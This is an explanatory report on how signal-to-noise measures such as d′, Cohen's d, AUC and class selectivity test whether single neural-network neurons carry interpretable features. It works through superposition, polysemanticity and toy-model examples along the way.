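# Signal-to-noise ratio as a test of whether single neurons carry interpretable features

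## What does it mean for one neuron to carry one feature?

An artificial neuron's signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) describes how clearly its output distinguishes inputs that have some property from inputs that lack it. A researcher picks a property, such as "this text is French", runs many texts through the network, and records one neuron's output on each. If the outputs for French texts are far above the rest, relative to the outputs' ordinary variation, the ratio is high, and people start to call the neuron a French neuron. Studies differ in the exact formula.

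The measure is used in interpretability, the field that tries to work out what happens inside trained networks. If every neuron stood for one recognisable thing, a researcher could understand a network by labelling its neurons and tracing the connections between them. Some neurons seem to work this way, but many don't, and even a neuron that seems to stand for one thing may have very little effect on what the network does.

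### What a neuron computes

A network passes its input through a series of layers, each made up of many neurons. A neuron multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight set during training and adds up the products, usually along with a constant. It then applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum, and the result is the neuron's activation. The textbook choice of function, ReLU, leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

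*Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) gives an example with two neurons in the same layer, both receiving the inputs 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The first neuron has weights of 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01. Multiplying each input by its weight gives 0.068, −0.008 and 0.606, which add up to 0.666. ReLU leaves positive values unchanged, so the neuron's activation is 0.666. The second neuron has weights of −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92. Its sum is about −3.02, which ReLU changes to zero.

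A convolutional network applies the same weights at every position in an image, so one set of weights produces a whole map of activations. *Feature Visualization* (2017) calls this map a "channel" and uses "neuron" for a single position in it, while Feucht and Bau mostly use "neuron" for the whole map. Getting one score per image requires reducing the map to a single number, such as its average or maximum.

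Transformers, the networks behind current language models, split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a running vector for each one. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this vector the residual stream. Each block of the network computes something from the stream and adds the result back to it. Attention blocks move information between tokens, while MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks process each token separately. The neurons discussed in this report are in the MLP blocks.

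An MLP neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and applies a nonlinearity, which gives it one activation per token. The network multiplies the neuron's fixed output vector by this activation and adds the product to the stream, where later blocks can use it. The neuron's contributions are therefore all multiples of the same vector, and the activation determines how large each one is.

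Many recent models, including the Llama and Gemma families, use gated neurons. A gated neuron computes two weighted sums, passes one of them through the nonlinearity and multiplies the results together. Their product, the neuron's activation, can be strongly positive or strongly negative, so the same neuron adds its output vector on some inputs and subtracts it on others (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025, *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*).

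Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) argue in *Toy Models of Superposition* that features have some reason, though no guarantee, to line up with the neurons of an MLP block, because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. The residual stream has no nonlinearity of this kind. One could rotate the stream, adjust all the weights that touch it to match, and get a model that behaves identically, so there is no special reason to expect a single coordinate of the stream to mean anything. The nonlinearity rules out this kind of rotation for MLP neurons.

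### Features, and neurons that mix them

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, define a feature as "a scalar function of the input", meaning any rule that assigns a number to each input. Taken literally, this is very broad and includes the number of commas in a sentence. In practice, researchers mean properties that a person could recognise and name. Elhage and colleagues found it hard to give a better definition in their toy-model paper, but they roughly meant something that would have its own neuron in a sufficiently large network.

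Anyone measuring a signal-to-noise ratio can mostly avoid this problem by choosing a property and labelling the inputs by hand or by rule. But the score then applies to the property the researcher chose, and the network may group inputs differently.

A monosemantic neuron responds to one coherent feature. The best-known examples are the curve detectors that Olah and colleagues describe in InceptionV1, an image classifier. Each responds to curved edges with a radius of around 60 pixels at one orientation. As the picture is rotated, the neuron's activation gradually falls while the activation of the detector for the next orientation rises.

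The standard example of a polysemantic neuron, one that responds to several unrelated features, is unit 55 in layer mixed4e of the same network. *Feature Visualization* examined it by starting from random noise and repeatedly altering the image to increase the neuron's activation. A version of this method that rewards variety produced images of cats, foxes and cars. Olah and colleagues later listed the neuron's triggers as cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They concluded that it isn't detecting some subtle quality that cats and cars share, because the generated images contain whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts.

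A neuron can respond to different-looking things without being polysemantic. InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects dog heads facing either way, which the network builds by detecting left-facing and right-facing heads separately and then combining them. Such neurons are usually called "multifaceted". People have to judge whether the facets belong together, which is not always easy. Polysemanticity was known earlier in neuroscience, where it is usually called "mixed selectivity", as *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) mentions.

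Polysemantic neurons make a network much harder to follow. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings feeds into another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them in effect represents 25 connections. Polysemantic neurons are also awkward to score. Suppose someone tests unit 55 as a detector of cat faces. Photographs of cars count as inputs without the feature, but they also raise the unit's activation, which widens the scatter of activations and lowers the ratio.

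### Superposition and its rivals

According to the superposition hypothesis, the leading explanation for polysemantic neurons, networks represent more features than they have neurons. Each feature has a direction, meaning a particular pattern of activation across many neurons, and the directions overlap a little. A space with 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 mutually perpendicular directions, but for vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. The overlap causes what Elhage and colleagues call interference, where the presence of one feature makes others look slightly present as well. If most features are absent from most inputs, interference is rare enough that the benefit of representing more features outweighs it, and nonlinearities can filter out much of the small interference that remains.

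*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which a single number stores two features. The first feature adds 1 and the second subtracts 1, so a positive value means the first is present and a negative value means the second is. This works unless both occur together, in which case they cancel and both appear to be absent. If each feature occurs independently in 1% of inputs, this happens on average once in 10,000 inputs.

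Some evidence suggests that real networks do something similar. Olah and colleagues found that InceptionV1 has a fairly pure car detector in one layer, but that the next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee and colleagues (2023) studied early-layer neurons in language models that respond to the phrase "social security". Each neuron also responds to many unrelated phrases, perhaps to some more strongly than to "social security". Yet the summed activations of three such neurons separated "social security" almost perfectly from the other word combinations they observed. A researcher who scored those neurons one at a time could easily conclude that the model has no clear representation of the phrase.

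If a layer has more features than neurons, its neurons must respond to more than one feature on average. But polysemantic neurons can also arise in several other ways, so finding one doesn't establish that the layer uses superposition.

Suppose two neurons each carry one feature. If the arrangement is rotated by 45 degrees, one neuron's activation tracks the sum of the two features and the other's tracks their difference. Both neurons are now polysemantic, but the feature directions are still at right angles, there are still as many neurons as features, and rotating back recovers both features. Shi and colleagues argue from this case that superposition should be defined by the feature directions rather than by how individual neurons respond.

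Chance can also make a neuron polysemantic. Before training, a network's weights are random, and one neuron may happen to be the best available starting point for two unrelated features. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al., 2024) shows that neurons can become polysemantic this way even when there are enough neurons for every feature to have its own. For example, 256 features form 32,640 pairs. If each pair has a 1 in 4,096 chance of starting out on the same neuron, about eight pairs will do so in a layer of 4,096 neurons, even though the layer has sixteen times as many neurons as features.

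In other cases, the researcher may have the wrong feature in mind. A neuron that fires for both lenders and riversides may be responding to the word "bank" rather than combining two concepts. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, separated the effects of word and meaning by comparing the same word with different meanings against different words with the same meaning. The shared word produced more overlap than the shared meaning in models from 110 million to 70 billion parameters. Similarly, a neuron that tracks wind chill would respond to low temperatures and to strong winds, and someone who tested for those two without knowing about wind chill would probably call it polysemantic.

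According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each of these contributes in a real trained model. Researchers also disagree about how common the problem is. In 2022 Elhage and colleagues thought that clean neurons were rare in large language models, but this view was disputed in 2026.

### What counts as noise

The vocabulary of signal and noise comes from communication engineering. A sender transmits a message over a channel, and the receiver picks up the message mixed with interference from other sources. To apply this to a neuron, let the message be whether the feature is present in the input. The activation is what the receiver gets, and the interference is everything else about the input that moves the activation. (This sense of "channel" has nothing to do with the maps in image networks.)

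Shi and colleagues split any linear measurement of a layer into a signal term from the feature of interest, a cross-talk term that sums the contributions of all the other features, and a residual for whatever the list of features leaves out. Suppose that French text adds 2 to a neuron's activation, capital letters add 1.5 and legal language adds 0.5. An ordinary French sentence and an English contract in capitals then both give an activation of 2, so we can't tell them apart from the activation alone.

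A trained network is usually deterministic, so the same input produces the same activation in every neuron, apart from tiny rounding differences in the hardware. (Chatbots vary their answers because the software picks each next token at random from the probabilities that the network has computed.) A biological neuron's response to the same picture varies from one showing to the next, and an experimenter can reduce this noise by averaging over repeated showings, but repeating an input to an artificial network doesn't help. The noise in a study of an artificial network is variation caused by other properties of the inputs, so it depends on which inputs the researcher collected and which feature they asked about. For example, unit 55's response to cars is noise to someone studying it as a cat detector, but signal to someone studying cars.

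### Revealing a feature and using it

So far we have asked whether the neuron's activation shows if the feature is present. Whether the network uses this neuron to act on the feature is a separate question. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021), a survey of the field, makes this distinction, noting that methods for matching neurons to concepts don't by themselves show that those neurons matter to the model's performance.

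Answering the second question requires looking at a neuron's effect on the network's output. In ablation, a researcher replaces the neuron's activation with zero, its average or some other value, and observes how the output changes. Attribution estimates such an effect, usually by multiplying the activation, or a change in it, by the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with the activation. These methods have the opposite limitation. Sajjad and colleagues observe that attribution can identify the neurons that matter to a prediction without showing what concepts those neurons have learned.

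The structure of a transformer neuron shows why the two answers can differ. Two neurons with identical input weights but different output vectors have the same activation on every input, so they have the same signal-to-noise ratio for every feature. One might make the model more likely to output French words while the other adds something that has no effect on any later layer. The ratio can't distinguish them because it doesn't depend on the output vector.

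*Zoom In* supports its case for curve detectors with evidence about both what the neurons' activation reveals and how later neurons use it. Olah and colleagues generated images that excite the neurons, checked which photographs do so, and tested artificial curves and rotated pictures. They then followed the connections forward and found that later neurons for circles and spirals take the curve detectors as inputs and use them as expected.

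## How is a neuron's signal-to-noise ratio calculated?

The numerator of a neuron's signal-to-noise ratio is usually the difference between the neuron's average activation on inputs with the feature and its average on inputs without it. Researchers differ mainly in what they divide this difference by, and some replace the ratio with a measure that ignores the spread of activations.

### Recording the activations

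The first step is a rule for deciding whether an input has the feature. "This text is French" works for most texts, though an English article that quotes a French sentence needs a decision. The researcher then collects inputs of both kinds. (The choice of inputs can change the result a great deal, as a later section explains.)

The researcher next records the neuron's activation, which has to be done at a stated position. In a transformer, a text of 20 tokens gives 20 activations for each neuron. Suppose the activation is 6 on one token and zero on the other 19. The text's maximum is 6, its average is 0.3, and its value at the last token is probably zero. Any of these could be used in the calculation. The researcher could also label each token and treat the tokens as separate inputs. For image networks, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for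 generalization*, averaged over each neuron's map of activations to get one number per image.

Let μ1 and σ1 be the mean and standard deviation of the neuron's activations when the feature is present, and let μ2 and σ2 be the mean and standard deviation when it is absent. The standard deviation measures how widely the values scatter around their mean, and its square is the variance.

### d′ and Cohen's d

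Consider a neuron A whose activations average 3 on inputs with the feature and 0 on inputs without it. In both cases they follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1. The simplest ratio is

d′ = (μ1 − μ2) / σ

which is 3 for neuron A. The symbol, pronounced "dee-prime", comes from signal detection theory, which describes how well an observer or a device can tell a signal from a noisy background. Psychologists, notably John Swets, adapted the theory to human perception and later to medical diagnosis.

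The formula has a single σ because it assumes that the scatter is the same with and without the feature. When the two differ, one has to combine them somehow. Cohen's d, which takes its name from the American statistician Jacob Cohen, uses a pooled standard deviation s:

d = (μ1 − μ2) / s, where s² = [(n1 − 1)σ1² + (n2 − 1)σ2²] / (n1 + n2 − 2)

Here n1 and n2 are the numbers of inputs with and without the feature. The pooled variance s² is an average of the two variances that gives more weight to the larger group. Some researchers use the plain average instead. The two methods give the same result when the groups are the same size, but can give very different results when the feature is rare.

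d also depends on where the activations are recorded. A ReLU sets neuron A's negative activations to zero, which narrows the spread of activations on inputs without the feature and raises their mean. With groups of equal size, d rises from 3 before the ReLU to about 3.2 after it.

Engineers usually define a signal-to-noise ratio in terms of power, which is proportional to the square of a signal's amplitude, and often express it in decibels. By that definition neuron A's ratio is 9, or about 9.5 decibels. So one author's 9 can be another's 3. Lin and Gifford (2026), in *Application of Ideal Observer for Thresholded Data in Search Task*, use the unsquared version to model how people find lesions in medical images, but they calculate it by way of the square:

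SNR² = Δᵀ K⁻¹ Δ

For a single measurement, this is d′². For several, Δ is the list of differences between the means, and K is the covariance matrix, which contains how much each measurement varies and how much they vary together. Three neurons that each have a d′ of 1.5, with uncorrelated noise, have a combined SNR² of 3 × 2.25 = 6.75, or a combined SNR of about 2.6. This illustrates how a few mediocre neurons, like the "social security" neurons described earlier, can together separate a feature well.

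### The ratio from gene screening

A formula that goes by the name "signal-to-noise" in many other fields comes from cancer research. In 1999 Golub, Slonim and colleagues, in *Molecular Classification of Cancer*, looked for genes that distinguish two types of acute leukaemia. They had bone marrow samples from 38 patients and measured the activity of 6,817 genes in each. They scored each gene by

(μ1 − μ2) / (σ1 + σ2)

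where the means and standard deviations are those of the logarithm of the gene's activity in each type of leukaemia. To carry this over to a network, read "neuron" for gene, "input" for patient and "feature" for leukaemia type.

When the two spreads are equal, this is half of d′, so neuron A scores 1.5. If a threshold lies k standard deviations below the upper mean and k above the lower one, it equals both μ1 − kσ1 and μ2 + kσ2, and solving for k gives the formula above. For neuron A, this threshold is also 1.5. If the activations are normal, as they are here, it classifies about 93% of the inputs in each group correctly.

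Golub and colleagues then classified each new patient by a weighted vote of the 50 best-scoring genes, in which genes with higher scores counted more. The vote was decisive for 29 of 34 new samples and correct for all 29. None of the 50 genes was uniformly high in one type and low in the other, so the accuracy came from combining them.

Golub and colleagues used the formula in 1999, though Kansabanik and Barbu (2024), in *Feature Selection for Latent Factor Models*, associate it with a 2003 paper on cancer classification. The wider idea of choosing inputs by signal-to-noise ratio goes back at least to Sumrell's 1996 master's thesis, *An Investigation of Preliminary Feature Screening Using Signal-To-Noise Ratios*, though Kansabanik and Barbu trace it to work on neural networks published in 2000. Sumrell added an artificial input of pure noise to the data. The "signal" for a real input was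 the sum of its squared weights in the network, and the "noise" was the same sum for the artificial input. An input that scored no better than the artificial one was a candidate for removal.

This ratio measures how heavily a network weights one of its inputs, without using activations. This is closer to measuring whether the network uses the input than whether the input separates two groups.

### Ratios of variances

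Another approach is to split the total variance of the activations into a part between the groups and a part within them. If a fraction p of the inputs have the feature, then

between-group variance = p(1 − p)(μ1 − μ2)²

within-group variance = pσ1² + (1 − p)σ2²

and the ratio is the first divided by the second. The approach extends easily to many groups, such as the classes of an image dataset, where there is no single pair of means to subtract.

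When the two groups have equal spread, the variance ratio is p(1 − p) times d′², where p is the fraction of inputs that have the feature. Neuron A's d′ is 3 however common the feature is, but its variance ratio is 2.25 if half of the inputs have the feature and about 0.009 if one in 1,000 do. A variance ratio therefore can't be interpreted without knowing how common the feature was in the data.

Kansabanik and Barbu's own signal-to-noise ratio is also a ratio of variances, but they calculate it within a single class. They fit a statistical model to that class's inputs and divide the variance that the model's hidden factors explain by the variance they don't explain. The calculation doesn't compare classes, so, as they acknowledge, a measurement with the same structure in many classes will score highly in all of them even though it does little to distinguish them.

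Neuroscientists often calculate the signal-to-noise ratio as a ratio of variances, which doesn't require specifying the feature a neuron responds to. They present each of a set of stimuli to an animal several times and measure how much of the variation in a neuron's response depends on the stimulus. *The Essential Complexity of Auditory Receptive Fields*, a study of responses to sound, treats each response as a repeatable part plus random noise. Because the noise on one trial is unrelated to the noise on another, the covariance between trials gives the variance of the repeatable part. Subtracting this from the total variance gives the noise variance, and the signal-to-noise ratio is the repeatable variance divided by the noise variance.

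One can also use the variance of the average responses to each stimulus as the signal, but this needs a correction. Suppose the true signal variance is 1, the noise variance is 4, and each stimulus appears 10 times. Averaging reduces the noise variance to 4/10 = 0.4, so the averages have a variance of 1.4, and the uncorrected ratio is 1.4/4 = 0.35 instead of 0.25. D'Agostino, Gilbert and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Neural Data Tokenizers*, subtract this excess. They apply the ratio to compressed codes for recordings of brain activity, using a session in which monkeys saw each image 11 or 12 times.

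Biological neurons tend to score low on such measures. *Processing of visual statistics of naturalistic videos in macaque visual areas* reports the share of variance that the stimuli explain, which equals SNR/(1 + SNR). Over ten showings of the same videos, the median share was 16% in visual area V1 and 12% in visual area V4, which correspond to SNRs of about 0.19 and 0.14.

The repeated-stimulus ratio is not useful for a deterministic network, because the noise variance is zero and the ratio is infinite for any neuron whose activation varies across stimuli. The low values for biological neurons therefore do not indicate what a good score would be for an artificial neuron.

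### The class selectivity index

Research on image networks often uses a measure without any spread in it. Morcos and colleagues borrowed the idea from neuroscience. They calculated a neuron's average activation for each class of image and then

selectivity = (μmax − μrest) / (μmax + μrest)

where μmax is the highest of the class averages and μrest is the average over all the other classes. The index is 0 if every class has the same average and 1 if the neuron is active for one class only. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) uses the same index with a tiny constant added to the denominator, which prevents division by zero for a "dead" neuron that is never active.

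Morcos and colleagues write that the index measures how well classes can be told apart along a given direction, but this holds only if neurons have similar spreads. Suppose a neuron's average activation is 3 for the class that activates it most and 1 for the rest. The index is 0.5 whether the standard deviation is 0.1 or 10, but Cohen's d is 20 in the first case and 0.2 in the second.

The index also depends on where zero lies. Neuron A's averages of 3 and 0 give it the maximum score of 1. If every activation were 10 higher, the index would fall to 3/23, or 0.13, while d′ would stay at 3. This dependence is reasonable after a ReLU, where zero means "off" and activations can't be negative. But gated neurons have negative activations, and averages of 2 and −1 would give an index of 3, which is outside the intended range.

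Morcos and colleagues point out a different limitation, that a neuron with a little information about every class would score low. Even a neuron with a lot of information can score low. If its average activation is 4 for five of ten classes and 0 for the other five, the index is only about 0.38, though the neuron may divide the classes perfectly into two halves. Morcos and colleagues repeated their analyses with mutual information, which does credit information about several classes, and got qualitatively similar results.

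Some papers calculate a class selectivity index with a different formula. *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (2017) uses only the images that activate a neuron most strongly, so inputs that activate it moderately don't affect the index. It weights each image's class label by the image's relative activation, and the index is high if one class dominates. Two papers can therefore report different "class selectivity" for the same neuron and both be correct.

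### Measures based on rank

If only the order of the activations matters, a natural measure is the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. For every possible activation threshold, the curve plots the share of inputs with the feature that exceed the threshold against the share of inputs without the feature that exceed it. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen input with the feature has a higher activation than a randomly chosen input without it, counting ties as half. An AUC of 0.5 means the neuron ranks inputs no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means every input with the feature has a higher activation than every input without it.

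Let X be the neuron's activation on a random input with the feature and Y its activation on a random input without it. If X and Y are normally distributed with equal spread, AUC can be calculated from d′ alone.

1. AUC is the probability that X − Y is greater than zero.
2. The mean of X − Y is μ1 − μ2. Its variance is σ² + σ² = 2σ², because the variances of independent quantities add up even when we subtract one quantity from the other. Its standard deviation is therefore σ√2.
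3. The difference of two independent normal variables is also normal. The chance that a normal variable is above zero is Φ(mean / standard deviation), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.
4. Therefore AUC = Φ((μ1 − μ2) / (σ√2)) = Φ(d′/√2).

For neuron A this gives Φ(2.12), or about 0.98. Lin and Gifford give the same relation in reverse, SNR = √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUC). They call Φ the error function, a related but different function, so code for the formula should use the normal cumulative distribution.

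Average precision is also based on rank. The inputs are sorted from the highest activation to the lowest. Each input that has the feature gets a fraction, which is the share of inputs up to and including that one that have the feature. Average precision is the mean of these fractions. If there are five inputs and the feature occurs in the first and fourth, the fractions are 1/1 and 2/4, so the average precision is 0.75. The AUC for the same list is 0.67, because an input with the feature outranks one without it in four of the six possible pairs.

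AUC and average precision use only the order of the activations, so the neuron's scale and zero point don't affect them. An uninformative neuron has an AUC of 0.5 however rare the feature is, but its average precision is roughly the feature's frequency.

### Rare features and neurons that rarely fire

Neuron A scores very well on most of these measures, but if its feature is rare, most of the inputs that activate it strongly can still lack the feature. Suppose the feature occurs in one input out of 1,000 and we count any activation above 3 as a detection. Among a million inputs, 1,000 have the feature, and half of those exceed the threshold because their average activation is 3. The other 999,000 inputs exceed it only 0.135% of the time, but that is still about 1,350 inputs. Only 500 of the roughly 1,850 detections are therefore correct, which is a precision of 27%.

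Raising the threshold from 3 to 4 increases the precision to about 83%, but the neuron's activation then exceeds the threshold for only 16% of the inputs with the feature. If half of all inputs had the feature, a threshold of 3 would have a precision of 99.7%. The neuron and its d′ are the same in all of these cases.

Neuron B has the opposite profile. Its activation is 30 on a tenth of the inputs with the feature and zero on all other inputs. If the feature is "French", the neuron might respond only to one particular French idiom. Its mean activation on inputs with the feature is 3, the same as neuron A's, but the standard deviation is 30 × √(0.1 × 0.9) = 9. Without the feature, both the mean and the standard deviation are zero, so the gene-screening ratio is 3/(9 + 0), or 0.33. An input with the feature outranks one without it 10% of the time and ties with it the other 90%, so the AUC is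 0.10 + 0.90/2 = 0.55, barely above chance, even though the feature is present whenever neuron B is active.

| Measure | Neuron A | Neuron B | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's d, groups of equal size | 3.0 | 0.47 | How far apart are the averages, relative to the scatter? |
| (μ1 − μ2)/(σ1 + σ2) | 1.5 | 0.33 | How many standard deviations from both averages can a threshold lie? |
| Class selectivity index | 1 | 1 | How unequal are the averages, leaving scatter aside? |
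| AUC | 0.98 | 0.55 | How often does an input with the feature outrank one without it? |
| Average precision, feature in 1 of 1,000 inputs | 0.38 | 0.10 | Do the inputs with the feature fill the top of the ranking? |
| Precision above a threshold of 3, same frequency | 27% | 100% | If the neuron is this active, how likely is the feature? |
| Share of the feature's occurrences above 3 | 50% | 10% | If the feature is present, how likely is the neuron to be this active? |

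Cohen's d for neuron B depends heavily on how one pools the variances, even when the formula is applied correctly. With equal groups, d is 0.47. In the million inputs, the feature is rare, so the inputs without it dominate the pooled variance. Their variance is zero, which shrinks the pooled standard deviation to about 0.28 and raises d to 10.5.

Neuron B also shows that converting d to AUC can mislead if the distributions aren't checked. Its d of 0.47 would imply an AUC of 0.63 if the activations were normal, but its actual AUC is 0.55. Average precision doesn't identify the neuron either, because it covers all occurrences of the feature and neuron B misses nine-tenths of them. Finding neurons of this kind requires measuring precision among the strongest activations and separately reporting how many occurrences those activations cover.

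### Why cut-offs are conventions

A researcher who wants to count "French neurons" has to choose a minimum d, and 2 is an arbitrary choice because classification improves gradually as d increases. For normal activations with equal spread, the AUC is 0.91 at a d of 1.9, 0.92 at 2, and 0.93 at 2.1. At a d of 2, a threshold halfway between the averages classifies 84% of each group correctly. But if the feature occurs once in 1,000 inputs, the same neuron with a threshold at its average activation for the feature has a precision of only about 2%.

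Other fields use very different thresholds. For behavioural research, Cohen labelled a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. A d of 0.8 corresponds to an AUC of 0.71, which would be poor for a detector. In imaging, a rule of thumb from the physicist Albert Rose is that a signal-to-noise ratio of at least 5 is needed to distinguish features of an image with certainty.

In neuroscience, a cut-off can persist because earlier studies used it. *Deep convolutional models improve predictions of macaque V1 responses to natural images* discarded neurons if the stimulus explained less than 15% of their variance. A later study, *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons*, kept the 15% cut-off because earlier work had used it. Applied to the video recordings from macaques, that cut-off would exclude more than half of the neurons in V4. The study of responses to sound used a minimum signal-to-noise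 ratio of 0.005 for some analyses, which kept 124 of 176 neurons. An explained share of 15% is equivalent to a ratio of about 0.18, some 35 times higher. The experiments differ in their stimuli and recording methods, so the two cut-offs needn't match, and neither can be assumed to suit a new setting.

Golub and colleagues called their choice of 50 genes "somewhat arbitrary", but found that predictors with 10 to 200 genes made no errors. To see whether the high scores could be due to chance, they shuffled the leukaemia labels 400 times and recalculated the scores. With the real labels, 709 genes scored above 0.30 in one direction, against a median of 173 with shuffled labels. The same test works for neurons, and it's especially useful after a search through thousands of them. It doesn't show whether a neuron is a good detector, though, because with enough inputs even a tiny difference in means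 will be distinguishable from chance.

A cut-off for d′ is easier to defend if it is based on how well the neuron needs to detect the feature. Suppose we want it to detect half of the feature's occurrences with 90% precision, and its activations are normally distributed with the same spread with and without the feature. If half of all inputs have the feature, a d′ of about 1.6 is enough. The required d′ rises to about 3.9 if one in 1,000 inputs has the feature, and to about 5.3 if one in a million does.

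## What makes the ratio high or low inside a network?

A neuron's signal-to-noise ratio depends on its weights and on how often other features occur in the inputs. A short calculation shows how much each matters, but it takes the weights as given, so we then need to ask what weights training tends to produce.

### Adding up the interference

Suppose a neuron gives a weight of 1 to one feature, the target, and small weights to m other features, +ε for half of them and −ε for the other half. Every feature is either present (1) or absent (0). Each of the others is present with probability p, independently of the target and of the rest. Leaving out the nonlinearity for now, we can calculate d′ as follows.

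1. The target raises the average activation by 1, so the numerator is 1.
2. A quantity that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has a variance of p(1 − p). Multiplying it by +ε or −ε multiplies the variance by ε².
3. The variances of independent quantities add up, so the noise variance is mε²p(1 − p).
4. Therefore d′ = 1 / (ε√(mp(1 − p))).

Let m be 10,000 and ε be 0.05. If p is 0.001, about ten of the other features are present at a time, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.16, and d′ is about 6.3. If p is 0.05, about 500 are present, the standard deviation is 1.09, and d′ is about 0.9. The AUC falls from almost exactly 1 to 0.74. The weights are the same in both cases, so the weights alone don't determine whether a neuron will look clean or noisy.

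The size of ε depends on how crowded the layer is. According to Shi and colleagues, r feature directions of equal length in w dimensions have an average squared overlap of at least (r − w) / (w(r − 1)). With 10,001 features in about 385 dimensions, the minimum overlap is 0.05. Doubling the width to 770 would allow overlaps of about 0.035, which would raise d′ from 6.3 to 9.1 when p is 0.001. A later section covers whether neurons are in fact more selective in larger language models. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) uses the same expression in its formula for cross-talk noise, multiplied by the average number of represented features present at once.

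Overlaps in real networks vary in size, and a single large one can outweigh thousands of small ones. Suppose the neuron also has an overlap of 0.5 with "starts with a capital letter", which is true of half the inputs. This adds 0.5² × 0.25 = 0.0625 to the noise variance. The other 10,000 features together contribute 0.025 when p is 0.001, so the total rises to 0.0875 and d′ falls from 6.3 to 3.4.

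The calculation also assumes that features occur independently. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) argues that interference behaves like noise when features are rare and weakly correlated, but can reinforce the signal when features are correlated. For example, if 20 of the features with an overlap of +0.05 occur exactly when the target does, they add another 1 to the difference in means and roughly double d′. Part of the neuron's score for the target then comes from those other features.

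### What a threshold removes

A network can filter out some interference. If the neuron has a bias of −0.5 followed by a ReLU, its activation is zero unless the weighted sum exceeds 0.5. When p is 0.001, interference alone crosses this threshold only if the features with positive overlaps outnumber those with negative overlaps by at least 11. With only about ten features present, this happens on fewer than one in 1,000 inputs. When p is 0.05, interference crosses the threshold on about 32% of the inputs without the target, so the filter is not very effective.

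Even in the clean case, if the target is as rare as the other features, a million inputs would give about 1,000 correct detections and about 600 false ones. Raising the threshold to 0.7 would cut the false detections to fewer than ten but miss about 4% of the target's occurrences.

A bias also shrinks the signal. A bias of −0.5 lowers the average activation when the target is present from 1 to 0.5. Cohen's d, measured on groups of equal size, falls from 6.3 to about 4.5, even though the neuron is now silent on nearly every input without the target. A lower d after the threshold therefore doesn't mean the filter failed.

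Negative interference is easier to deal with because a ReLU turns it into zero. This is one reason features in the toy networks that Elhage and colleagues trained often share a dimension by pointing in opposite directions.

### When does a feature get a dimension of its own?

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress a list of feature values into fewer numbers and then recover the list. They set how often each feature was present and how important it was, meaning how heavily the training penalised errors in recovering it. A network could leave a feature out, give it its own dimension, or have it share dimensions with other features. When features were present most of the time, the network kept only the most important ones, one per dimension. As features became rarer, it represented more of them by having some share dimensions, starting with the less important ones.

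Shi and colleagues consider the simplest case, in which a network has one dimension for two on-or-off features, each present with probability p. If the network stores only the first feature, it makes an error whenever the second is present, for an average error of p. If it stores both in opposite directions, as in the earlier example of two features in one number, it makes two errors whenever both are present, for an average error of 2p². Storing both is therefore better if p is below 1/2. At p = 0.01, the average errors are 0.01 for storing one feature and 0.0002 for storing both.

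The features' relative importance changes this calculation. If errors on the second feature have only a tenth of the weight, ignoring it gives a loss of 0.1p and sharing gives a loss of 1.1p², so sharing is better only if p is below about 0.09. If the second feature is ten times as important as the first, the limit is again about 0.09, but above it the network should drop the first feature instead.

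These examples concern dimensions, which needn't align with neurons. To study neurons, Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the middle layer. They trained a five-neuron network on ten features of decreasing importance, repeating the training 1,000 times at each level of feature rarity, and examined the best result.

| How often each feature is present | Neurons with one feature | What the other neurons do |
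|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 5 | There are none |
| About 20–50% | 3 | Two neurons share three features |
| About 15% | 2 | Three neurons share five features |
| About 12% | 1 | Four neurons share six features |
| About 5–8% | 0 | Five neurons share eight features |
| 4% or less | 0 | Each feature has its own pair of neurons |

With fixed weights, rarer features interfere less often, so d′ goes up. But during training, rarity makes it worthwhile to put more features on the same neurons, which adds new sources of noise. A network trained on rare features therefore may not have clean neurons for them.

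*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) finds a similar pattern in a different toy model. It treats each feature's share of the available dimensions as a number between 0 and 1, and finds that many features get either nothing or a full dimension, depending on their importance. According to Shi and colleagues, features in that model share dimensions only if their distribution has heavier tails than a normal distribution, as measured by kurtosis. On-or-off features meet this condition if they are present in less than about 21% or more than about 79% of inputs. Even then, only features of intermediate importance share dimensions.

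Elhage and colleagues also trained networks with 40 neurons to calculate the absolute values of 100 features, a task that requires the nonlinearity. When the features were moderately rare, the neurons for the most important features tended to be monosemantic. Many other neurons had one primary feature with a large weight and a few secondary features with smaller weights. The strongest activations of such a neuron come almost entirely from its primary feature, while its weaker activations are a mixture, so it can have high precision above a high threshold but a mediocre d′.

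Too little training can make features in these experiments seem to share dimensions. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reran the first type of toy network with 20 features and 20 dimensions, where every feature should end up with its own dimension. When each feature was present in only 1% of inputs, about 82% of the features seemed to share dimensions. The network had not trained long enough to learn features that appeared so rarely.

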